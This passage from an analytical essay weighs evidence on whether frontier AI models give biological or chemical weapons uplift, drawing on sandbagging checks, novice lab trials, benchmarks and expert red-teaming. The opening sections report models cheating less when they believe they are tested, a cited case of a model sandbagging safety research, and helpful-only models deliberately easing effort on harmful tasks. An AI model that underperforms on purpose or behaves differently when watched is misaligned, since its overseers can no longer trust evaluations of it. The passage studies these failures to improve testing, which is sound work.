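Barnett and Thiergart suggest that sophisticated actors could find it easier to do the work themselves than to spend resources getting help from an AI system, as long as the system doesn't significantly exceed human abilities or allow large-scale automation. This is less reassuring than it was in 2024, because a developer now thinks its model could speed up expert teams.

### Sandbagging and test awareness

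Testers can also miss a capability because the system deliberately underperforms, which is called sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues described sandbagging as hypothetical and thought the frontier models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. They also considered it less relevant to misuse than to AI systems with aims of their own.

The concern that models behave differently when they recognise a test is harder to set aside now. The second *International AI Safety Report*, which drew on research from 2025, found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) later discussed the company's audits of how its models behave in simulated situations. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as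 a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

A small experiment suggests that the change can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat, and it cheated 34% of the time. When the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. The post describes these results as very tentative. In *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them*, N8 Programs (2026) cites an OpenAI report of GPT-6 Astra sandbagging safety research as one of several early signs of scheming.

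None of these findings concerns weapons, and a model that cheats less when it expects a test won't necessarily pretend to know less biology. But testers could use the same design for capability evaluations by running each task with and without a statement that it is a test. A large difference in scores would be a clear warning, but a small one would be only mildly reassuring, because the model might recognise the test even without the statement.

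Test awareness can also make a model more helpful. In one transcript, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5 justified helping with a biology task partly on the grounds that it was being evaluated. When Anthropic tried to suppress internal signals related to test awareness, several kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, but assistance with CBRN weapons stayed rare. That experiment measured the model's willingness to help, not its ability. Anthropic's measures of test awareness also agreed only weakly with each other, so it isn't clear how completely the researchers had suppressed it.

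The usual remedy for sandbagging is to fine-tune the model on examples of the task done well, which pushes it to use abilities it may be hiding. Goemans and colleagues argue that a scheming model could not get around this without a sudden jump in capability, which developers might notice from trends across a family of models. But fine-tuning may fail to bring out an ability if the examples are poor or the training doesn't generalise. Barnett and Thiergart add that testers can't provide examples of skills beyond human ability, or of threats nobody has thought of.

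Fine-tuning a model to test for weapons capabilities is also difficult because a good set of training examples would itself be dangerous. Testers can fine-tune on harmless biology instead, but then they have to assume that any improvement would carry over to the dangerous tasks.

### Helpful-only models that hold back

Even helpful-only models can be reluctant to help. In the June system card, Anthropic described a check of 2,440 test transcripts. Of these, 1,700 came from automated biology tests of a helpful-only version of Mythos 5, and the rest from tests of Mythos 5 on cybersecurity and AI research. Anthropic used another model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort, and for anything else unusual. A researcher then reviewed the nine transcripts that scored above a set level.

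In six of the nine cases, the helpful-only model considered refusing but decided to make a proper effort. In two others, it reasoned that it should not try too hard at the harmful part of a task. In the ninth, it only decided not to game a benchmark, which was harmless. The eight cases of reluctance are about 0.5% of the 1,700 biology transcripts.

Anthropic thought this was unlikely to have affected its conclusions much. The model's doubts did not appear to cause refusals or materially worse work. It generally disclosed the limitations of its answers, so an expert working with it would probably have noticed any reluctance and overcome it. Several of the most important tests used tasks that weren't particularly harmful, so the model had little reason to hold back.

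These are good reasons, but they mostly concern visible reluctance. The check would probably have missed a model that underperformed without revealing this in its reasoning or its answer. Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as one of its most capable models at controlling what its reasoning contains. The June check also covered only automated tests, none of which was critical to the company's verdict. The eight cases are therefore less worrying, but the check is only indirect evidence about the exercises that mattered most.

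A similar check in September covered 800 transcripts, 500 of them from biology tests of a helpful-only Mythos 5.1, and found no signs of sandbagging that would have affected the results. The company did report that this version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, but again concluded that the effect was not significant.

The helpful-only version could simply be worse at science than the released model, and this may matter more than sandbagging. Anthropic said that some of the weaknesses its red-teamers found, such as guessed figures and a lack of new ideas, may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version they used. The company concluded that Mythos 5.1 can't replace rare experts partly because of such weaknesses, so the tests may have understated the model's capabilities. For Mythos 5, the company had not directly compared the helpful-only version with the final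 one, but expected their relevant capabilities to be broadly similar. Giving both versions the same harmless scientific tasks would be a fairly simple way to check.

### What counts as failure

The strength of the premise that the system failed the tasks depends on how far below the threshold the system scored. The AI Security Institute considers the template a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities, and says that confidence should decrease as results approach the threshold. A small model that scores close to zero on everything is probably safe even if the testers missed half of what it can do, but missing a little could make the conclusion wrong for a model just below the threshold.

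For known weapons, the argument no longer works on the most capable models because they are already too close to being able to help. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities and relies on safeguards to keep the risk low. It still argues from the model's weaknesses that the model falls short of CB-2, but this is a judgement based on many kinds of evidence rather than on a single score.

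In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card for the newest models, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that they don't reach CB-2 but asks what result would have changed the verdict. It is fair to ask this of any developer that argues from inability, because outsiders can't tell whether a system really failed if nobody said in advance what would count as success.

### How long a negative result lasts

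A test result becomes less reliable with time, even if nobody changes the model. Barnett and Thiergart note that scores on some benchmarks have risen steadily with the same underlying model. The template recommends that testers follow public leaderboards and developer forums to learn about new techniques, but some people have good reasons to keep their techniques secret.

Suppose the best score anyone can get from a model rises by r points a month, and that a new technique could add another j points at any time. If the current score is T and help becomes substantial at D, the result is safe to rely on for about

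(D − T − j) / r months

With D at 70, T at 40, r at 5 and j at 10, this is four months. If j is 30, it is zero. Developers can estimate r from past improvements, but they have little basis for estimating j, because it depends on techniques nobody has invented yet.

Developers also use negative results to judge whether it is safe to train a more capable model. They test for precursor capabilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and if they find none, they assume that some further progress is safe. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this inference, compared with three behind tests of an existing model. The least secure is probably that the gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability is large enough for testers to notice the precursor in time. The two could also appear together if the same advance produces both. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026)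 lists sudden changes in capability as a limitation of its assessment of misaligned AI.

Frequent testing helps. Anthropic published its CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5 in June 2026 and its verdict on Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Three weeks later, it reported that Claude Opus 5.5 also fell short of the threshold, because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept that model below it. Anthropic released the next versions on 9 November (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks someone will eventually find a way to overcome the weaknesses these models share, and is not convinced that current methods would detect this in advance.

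Testing each new model does not update the results for older ones. People who still have access to an older model can use it with the latest tools.

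## Controlled trials of whether AI helps novices

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, but uplift also depends on the person using it. The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people the model and see whether they do better than people without it.

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly divide novices into two groups, give one group the AI system and compare the groups' success rates. They compare groups because the same novice cannot attempt a task for the first time both with and without AI. Random assignment makes the groups likely to be similar in talent and motivation, so the difference in success rates is an estimate of average uplift.

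The first well-known studies of this kind tested written work, not the ability to do laboratory work. In 2024, RAND, a US research organisation, and OpenAI each had people work on biological attack scenarios, some with a language model and others with only the internet. Neither found a statistically significant advantage for the people with a model. In OpenAI's study, experts with a model scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and students with a model scored 0.25 points higher, but differences this small could have been due to chance. RAND's participants used public models that refused some requests, so the result may reflect refusals as much as inability.

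### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the trial between June and August 2025 for Active Site, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities in biology. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had very little laboratory experience. Most earlier studies of hands-on work were short or had no more than about ten participants.

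Seventy-seven people were randomly assigned to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Each group had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The model group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in. They then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions.

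Participants did a warm-up, three core tasks and a final measurement task, which together were a harmless proxy for the skills needed to make a virus. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome, whether a participant completed all three core tasks. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from. These precautions matter because the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, helped fund the trial. The funders had no authority over the design, however.

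Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). If the models made no difference, the model group would do at least this well by chance about three times in four. The table takes the differences from the paper and the rates for each task from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers.

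| Task | Models and internet | Internet alone | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Liquid handling (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Production of a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
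| RNA measurement (final task) | 10% | 7% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

None of the differences is statistically significant, since every interval includes zero.

### What the interval leaves open

A 95% interval is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. For the main outcome, the interval for the difference between the groups runs from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9. The model group was 0.79 times as likely to succeed as the internet group, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Readers can check a possible effect against both intervals by applying it to the internet group's 6.6% success rate.

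| Success rate with models, if the rate without is 6.6% | Gain in points | Ratio | Inside the difference interval? | Inside the ratio interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 9.9% | 3.3 | 1.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 13.2% | 6.6 | 2 | Yes, just | Yes |
| 16.4% | 9.9 | 2.5 | No | Yes |
| 19.7% | 13.2 | 3 | No | No |

The trial therefore gives good evidence against a tripling but almost none against a 50% increase. Only one of the intervals excludes a ratio of 2.5, because the internet group's true success rate may be lower than the 6.6% observed. If it is low enough, models could multiply it by 2.5 and still add fewer than 6.9 points.

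Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish the core tasks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a record of accurate forecasts to predict the result. Their median predictions were 12% for the internet group and 27% for the model group. The predicted gains of 22 and 15 percentage points are well outside the trial's interval, but both amount to slightly more than a doubling, which the trial doesn't rule out. The forecasters badly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but they may still have been right about how much the models would multiply the novices' chances.

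A real weapons project would be harder than three separate tasks in a well-stocked laboratory, so a novice's chance of success would be much lower than 6.6%. A limit of 6.9 points on the gain from AI is therefore of very little use for judging how much AI would help. The ratio of success rates with and without AI might carry over better, though nobody has tested this, and the trial does not rule out a ratio above two.

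The low success rates also made the trial less sensitive. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group's success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's.

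Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI made people 1.32 times as likely to complete the core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The estimate is above one, even though fewer people in the AI group completed those tasks, because the model also uses results from the tasks on which that group did better. Active Site publicly reports this range, rounded to 0.69 to 2.4, instead of the wider one from the raw counts. For a typical task of this kind, the pooled estimate is 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Pooling is a sensible use of sparse data, but the researchers chose the model after seeing the results, so these figures deserve less weight than the registered result.

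### Signs of a smaller benefit

The best evidence that the models helped comes from cell culture. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the model group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the internet group. The difference is statistically significant on its own (P = 0.025), but Hong and colleagues tested four tasks as secondary outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. Four independent tests at the 5% level have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive.

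The model group also finished cell culture about six days sooner on average, and its successful participants typically needed three attempts instead of four. Six days is a fairly large saving in an eight-week trial, and saving time also counts as uplift. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in speed on the other core tasks.

They then divided the tasks into smaller steps and found that the model group was ahead on 21 out of 22. The steps are far from independent, so this is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be. Anyone who reached the fifth step of a task had already passed the first four, so a few extra people starting a task could put their group ahead at every step. The finding is still useful because more people in the model group started the tasks, which is necessary for a project to succeed.

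Over the eight weeks, people in the model group became less convinced that the models were helping, while people in the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Some people in the model group may have used the models poorly. About 40% of the group never uploaded an image, for instance, although a photograph might have helped a model identify the problem. But people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so it isn't clear that heavier use would have changed the result.

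### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

A trial will produce the same null result whether the model gives bad advice or the participants lack the manual skill to follow good advice. The difference affects how long the result remains useful, because a developer may correct bad advice in the next version, but novices would still need practice to gain the skill.

In November 2026, researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reported what they found in the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) concentrated on a step in the DNA assembly task where participants had to make certain choices on a computer before they began the hands-on part. The researchers expected models to be particularly useful for this step.

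Of the 77 people in the model group, 60 reached this step, and the original analysis coded 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 completed the task, so nearly all the failures appeared to have happened at the laboratory bench. But many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of them right, and then used wrong ones. When Rodriguez and colleagues recoded people by what they used in their final attempt, 27 had made the wrong choice. Another four had chosen correctly but used an unsuitable method, which left 29 people whose choices could have worked.

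The success rate in the hands-on part therefore rises from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). Rodriguez and colleagues say it "could be as high as" 41%, and there is good reason to treat that figure as an upper limit. People who made better choices may also have been better in the laboratory. Someone who chose correctly at first, failed in the laboratory and then switched to a wrong choice would also count as having failed at the computer.

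If all 60 people had made workable choices and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the model group would have completed the task. That is 32%, compared with 18% in the internet group, so the model group would have been 14 points ahead instead of slightly behind. This rough calculation assumes the most favourable case for the models. A proper estimate would also require the number of people in the internet group who failed because of wrong choices.

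Faulty advice therefore explains part of the null result. Hong and colleagues had also reported that the models often made mistakes in the computer-based work, and that the model group requested materials sooner but was about as likely as the internet group to request the right ones. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope much better with badly written prompts. They conclude that a new trial could find more uplift. This is plausible, but they checked the models' advice rather than watching novices use it.

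Another trial from early 2026 suggests that models help novices much more when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports on 10 people without a scientific background who answered written questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience who did longer computing tasks. Scale Labs, which ran the study with SecureBio and university researchers, says that across eight sets of tasks, novices with AI consistently outperformed those with internet search alone and beat trained experts on several. Ten people are too few to represent novices in general, and the trial included no laboratory work.

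### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. If weapons work depends on it, a language model may explain everything correctly and still leave a novice unable to do the work. People who find the Active Site result reassuring usually do so for this reason.

Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that tacit knowledge is a serious barrier. Delicate laboratory procedures depend on muscle memory and on recognising how things should look and feel, which people learn from hands-on mentors rather than from reading. A model trained on text has little of this to pass on. Supporters of this view also point out that well-funded weapons programmes have often achieved much less than their backers expected, partly because skilled people were scarce. The trial fits this account fairly well. Its participants had equipment, materials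 and 156 hours of laboratory time, but only nine of the 153 finished the core tasks. Of the 29 people in the model group whose choices could have worked, 17 failed at the hands-on part.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak make the opposing case in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that "tacit knowledge" covers a range of skills. They think a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while the judgement to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. As evidence that these skills are common, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees that US universities awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students a year who enter iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems.

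Those numbers show that many people can learn laboratory work, but most of them had teachers. The cell culture result is better evidence for Jia and colleagues' view, because more than half of the internet group succeeded without a teacher at a task that seemed to need this kind of skill. Hong and colleagues describe the success rate as much higher than anticipated, but they had assumed 53% when planning the trial and observed 55%. They were surprised by how few people completed the other two core tasks. They had assumed success rates of 58.5% and 42% for the internet group, but observed 18% and 12%.

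Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further and conclude from examples that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Such examples are useful evidence about the models, but they can't show that a novice would manage to follow the guidance. Revill and Jefferson argue more moderately that information technology has partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. A video can show a movement that is hard to describe, which probably explains why both groups in the trial valued YouTube so highly.

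AI may also get better at teaching hands-on skills. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes a system that assists people while they work. After a week of training with it, junior scientists got results in one procedure that a professor involved in the project couldn't tell from an expert's. The trainees were already scientists, though, and a week with a good human teacher might have worked as well.

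The evidence best supports the view that a lack of practical skill is a real barrier for novices, but an uneven one, and lower than the headline result suggests. Even a high barrier would be weak evidence that an AI system is incapable of helping, because the barrier reflects the user's limits. A trained technician already has the practical skill and might need only the knowledge that a model can supply. Hong and colleagues excluded such people from the trial.

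### What a null result can show

The Active Site result covers novices using mid-2025 models for eight weeks. Participants could switch between three companies' products, and two new models became available during the trial. OpenAI's models generated about 42% of the text, Google DeepMind's 33% and Anthropic's 26%. One model could have helped a great deal while others didn't, and the combined result might not show it, so none of the three companies can cite the trial as proof that its own model gives no uplift.

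Public safety depends mostly on the few people who are unusually determined or talented, and they may gain more from a model than the average student does. Hong and colleagues looked for groups that benefited more, for example because of their reasoning ability or their previous experience with biology or language models. They found none, but only the cell culture task had enough successes to check. Their trial also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the tasks into one project. They warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

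Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in interpreting laboratory data, but it tests AI agents rather than novices. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters that Parry and colleagues surveyed expected 7% of the model group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026. They made that forecast before the reanalysis, which might have led some of them to change it.

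Trials are slow, which is one reason for the gap. METR (2026), a research organisation that employs one of the trial's senior authors, reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new leading models came out while it was running. METR recommends a trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests that companies run before each release are still reliable. It also expects trials of expert teams to be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at novel research is difficult to define.

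A regulator using a trial as evidence of inability should look at the upper end of the confidence interval, not at whether the difference is statistically significant. Otherwise a developer could get a reassuring result by running a very small trial. If ten people used a model, ten did not, and nobody in either group succeeded, the difference would be zero. But the true success rate with the model could still be as high as 26%, because at that rate all ten people would fail about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

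Drug regulators have a similar problem when a company wants to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. The company has to state the largest acceptable difference in advance, and the confidence interval then has to rule out anything larger. An AI developer would likewise state the largest acceptable uplift before the trial. If that were one percentage point and about 6% of people succeeded in each group, the trial would need roughly 4,300 people per group, even if the two groups did equally well. With a harder proxy task, fewer people would succeed, so the trial would need fewer participants to meet the same percentage-point limit, but it would measure the ratio of the two success rates even less precisely.

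A null result can still reasonably change estimates of the risk. After learning the results, 65 forecasters gave a new estimate of the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which seems a sensible response to one trial with nine successes.

METR limits its proposal to releases that a company can reverse, such as a hosted model whose safeguards the company can tighten if a trial finds that the model helps novices. The developer of an open-weight model would have to finish the trial before publishing the weights.

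## Benchmarks, expert red-teaming and the developers' verdicts

A laboratory trial takes longer than the time between model releases, so companies judge most models on quicker evidence. Some of it comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a program can usually score, and much of the rest comes from expert red-teaming.

### What the benchmarks ask

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies for the research group Epoch AI. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. As far as Ho and Berg could tell, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not said whether they tested for biological risk.

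The benchmarks differ widely in how closely they resemble real work. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry, which Ho and Berg compare to a science quiz. LAB-Bench covers ordinary research tasks. In one part, the model must find errors that the test writers put into published laboratory protocols. Success is weak evidence of danger, because real mistakes may look different and an attacker could read the correct protocol.

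SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is harder. Test-takers must work out what has gone wrong in a virology experiment, often with a photograph, and the test's writers tried to choose problems whose answers nobody can look up. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench because it tests practical judgement that would matter to someone working with viruses.

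Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the VCT, compared with the experts' 22.1%. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's newest flagship model scored about 61% on both the VCT and a revised version that makes it harder to guess answers from a question's wording. The model therefore probably isn't relying on such shortcuts.

The VCT contains only questions with written answers, and the virologists who took it can also do the experiments, so these scores don't show that the models are better virologists. But on this kind of question, a novice with a failed experiment and a photograph of it can now get better written advice than the average specialist gave on the test.

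Small differences between scores mean very little. When Anthropic updated the software that runs the VCT, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, although neither model had changed.

### From a score to a risk

A low score on a good benchmark is more informative than a high one. Ho and Berg argue that a model that does badly probably adds little biological risk, while one that does well may or may not be dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones would pass a benchmark. Failing would then divide the odds that a model is dangerous by eight (0.40 ÷ 0.05), while passing would multiply them by only about 1.6 (0.95 ÷ 0.60).

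Benchmarks could therefore support an inability argument while models were failing them, but leading models now mostly pass. In early 2023, AI systems scored below human experts on most public biology benchmarks. By mid-2025, they scored clearly above them, with near-perfect results on many benchmarks.

Researchers at RAND looked for the questions that can still tell models apart. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In a common version of it, the chance of a correct answer is

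P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a measures how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The information that one answer gives about ability is a² × P(1 − P), which is highest when P is 50%. A question that a model gets right 99% of the time gives only about a twenty-fifth as much (0.0099 against 0.25).

Ellison and colleagues found that many benchmark tasks are no longer useful for evaluating leading models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter more for real-world risk. A flat average score across a benchmark could therefore hide progress on those tasks.

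Nobody has a reliable way to convert a benchmark score into uplift. SecureBio, which makes the VCT, called this an open question in its *2025 in Review*. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who spent many years in and around biodefence, reviewed the literature on it in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026). The review mainly discusses how far the measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk and what work remains to connect the two.

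The Active Site trial is a rough check on whether benchmark scores predict how much models help novices. When the trial began in June 2025, models had already passed the virologists' average on the VCT, but the small trial found no significant benefit for novices. From the benchmark scores alone, one would probably have expected a larger effect.

The benchmarks also leave out what sceptics consider the hardest parts of a weapons project, such as manual skill and getting access to a laboratory unnoticed. Ho and Berg accept this but think sceptics may overstate the problem, since many people already have laboratory access. They conclude that the published tests make it plausible that a model can enable an amateur to make a biological weapon, but are not strong evidence of it.

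Outsiders know even less about companies' own tests. In one trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's threshold for concern was a fivefold improvement over an internet-only score of 25%. Ho and Berg point out that this would be 125%, and that Anthropic had not explained whether scores could exceed 100%. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed marking scheme for a weapons plan could help someone write one, but disclosing the range of the scale would probably not.

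### What a panel of experts can exclude

Unlike a benchmark, an expert can follow up on a vague answer, notice a confidently stated mistake or work through a whole scenario with the model.

A single expert can reveal a danger, but a panel that finds nothing may have missed one. Suppose a model can give dangerous help, and each expert independently has a 30% chance of eliciting it. Three experts will all miss it 34% of the time (0.7³), and ten will all miss it about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). If the danger lies in a narrow speciality, so that each expert has only a 1% chance, ten experts will all miss it 90% of the time. Experts with similar training also tend to try similar things, so the real chance that they all miss it is higher.

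Expert red-teamers can't test whether a dangerous plan would work. They rate it on paper, so they can overrate a plan that would fail in practice or dismiss one that would succeed. Their ratings also depend on what they already know. An expert may find nothing new in an answer that would have saved a less experienced person months.

### The Mythos 5.1 exercise

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked experts in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate the result on the company's uplift scale, which runs from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts gave it 3, which means its help was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's. A third found it a very weak assistant and gave it 0. The median rating from the biology experts was 2. No expert has yet given one of the company's models a 4, the level of a world-leading expert.

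With so few ratings, the choice between median and average makes a large difference. The three chemistry ratings were 3, 3 and 0, so the median is 3 but the average is 2. The 0 could mean that the model is useless in that expert's speciality, that the expert used it badly, or that the expert already knew everything it offered.

For an inability argument, the highest rating matters more than the median, because an attacker who gets specialist-level help can use it even if other people got less. Anthropic claims only that the model falls short of CB-2. Two ratings of 3 would be hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that the model can't give substantial help with chemistry.

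Chemistry also gets much less testing than biology. The automated tests Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.1 were all biological, so its public evidence on chemistry depends heavily on the three experts who disagreed. A year earlier, Anthropic had no chemical evaluations for Claude Sonnet 4.5, internal or external, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares the tests of eight companies.

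Anthropic also had some of its own science-trained fellows attempt the exercise, with instructions similar to the experts'. The model contributed substantially to their plans, but the plans had significant gaps and reviewers rated them only marginally feasible. The experts rated their own scenarios largely feasible. This suggests that the user's expertise still made a difference, though the experts were rating work they had helped to produce.

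### Specialists and generalists

The most direct evidence on whether a model can replace rare experts came from a harmless task. Anthropic gave small teams 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Each team had someone skilled in using language models and a biologist with a doctorate, who was either a plant disease specialist or a general microbiologist. If the teams with specialists did no better than those with generalists, the model had presumably made up for what the generalists lacked.

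In the June 2026 exercise with Mythos 5, two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The specialists included two world-leading experts in subjects close to the task. Anthropic called the result the strongest sign from any single evaluation that the model might be near CB-2.

Six teams are too few to measure the difference precisely. If the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five (3/6 × 2/5). The result is consistent with the AI model having removed the specialists' advantage, but it would also not be very surprising if the specialists had kept a small one.

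The September exercise with Mythos 5.1 had five teams, and this time the two with specialists did slightly better. The graders still couldn't reliably tell which submissions came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic and the organisation that ran the exercise concluded that generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise, although specialists remained modestly better at spotting technical details. The change since June probably reflects who happened to take part, since the newer model was not weaker overall.

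The graders in June estimated that the teams' work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. That would be a large saving, but every team had the model, so nobody measured how long the task takes without it. In September, seven of the nine participants said that they could not have completed the task without the model, but they hadn't tried to.

Anthropic ran a controlled comparison in chemistry for Mythos 5, in which seven chemists with doctorates worked with the model and three worked with only the internet. The people with the model did significantly better, and their uplift ratings clustered at a moderate level. The control group was so small that one unusually good or bad chemist would make up a third of it.

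### Why Anthropic placed the model below CB-2

If generalists can nearly match specialists, the conclusion that Mythos 5.1 can't replace rare experts must rest on other evidence. Anthropic bases it on weaknesses that its testers kept finding. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new and tended to accept a user's framing of a problem even when the framing was poor. It sometimes misreported the conclusions of published papers. It also gave estimates without saying how uncertain they were, and wrote plans that ignored limits the user had set.

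These grounds are reasonable. A world-leading expert should tell a team when its approach is wrong, so a model that reassures the team until somebody challenges it is a poor substitute. The crop exercise gave teams a defined problem and 16 hours, whereas a novel weapons programme would take much longer and small errors could add up.

However, the weaknesses are in general reasoning rather than in knowledge of weapons, so an improvement unrelated to biology could remove them. Anthropic found that better prompting and supporting software already reduced some of them, though the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained even after persistent effort. It is also unclear how far the shortage of new ideas extends beyond biology. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 two months later, it said the model had solved two open problems in black hole physics. One possible explanation is that a model can check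 its own work in mathematical physics, while work in biology has to be tested by experiment. If so, the weakness depends partly on how quickly a user can test the model's suggestions.

Anthropic gives the automated tests less weight in its verdict. In a test of designing biological sequences, Mythos 5.1 matched the best of 57 people Dyno Therapeutics had tested since 2018, and one of the model's eight attempts at predicting how sequences would perform beat all of them. It also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. A year or two earlier, a developer could have cited failure on such tests as evidence of inability. Anthropic now calls its automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" for a decision about models of this class.

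### The outside review

In September 2026, outside reviewers examined the evidence Anthropic had published on Mythos 5.1. They agreed that the model probably doesn't cross CB-2 but criticised how the company had reached that conclusion.

Their main objection was that the panels were too small. They estimated that fewer than ten experts might have taken part in some of the most important exercises, with only three rating the model's help on chemical weapons. They wanted Anthropic to recruit more experts and to develop new automated tests, because expert panels may be too slow to keep up with new models. Larger panels would help, but 30 experts would still have about a 74% chance of missing a danger that only one person in a hundred would think to look for (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74).

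The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic had given the model too little compute in the sequence-design test. The human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, which would cost about $50 at public prices. At wages of $150 to $250 an hour, each participant's time was worth $300 to $750. The reviewers estimated that the participants had received two to ten times the resources the model did, and asked Anthropic to show how the model's score changed with a larger budget.

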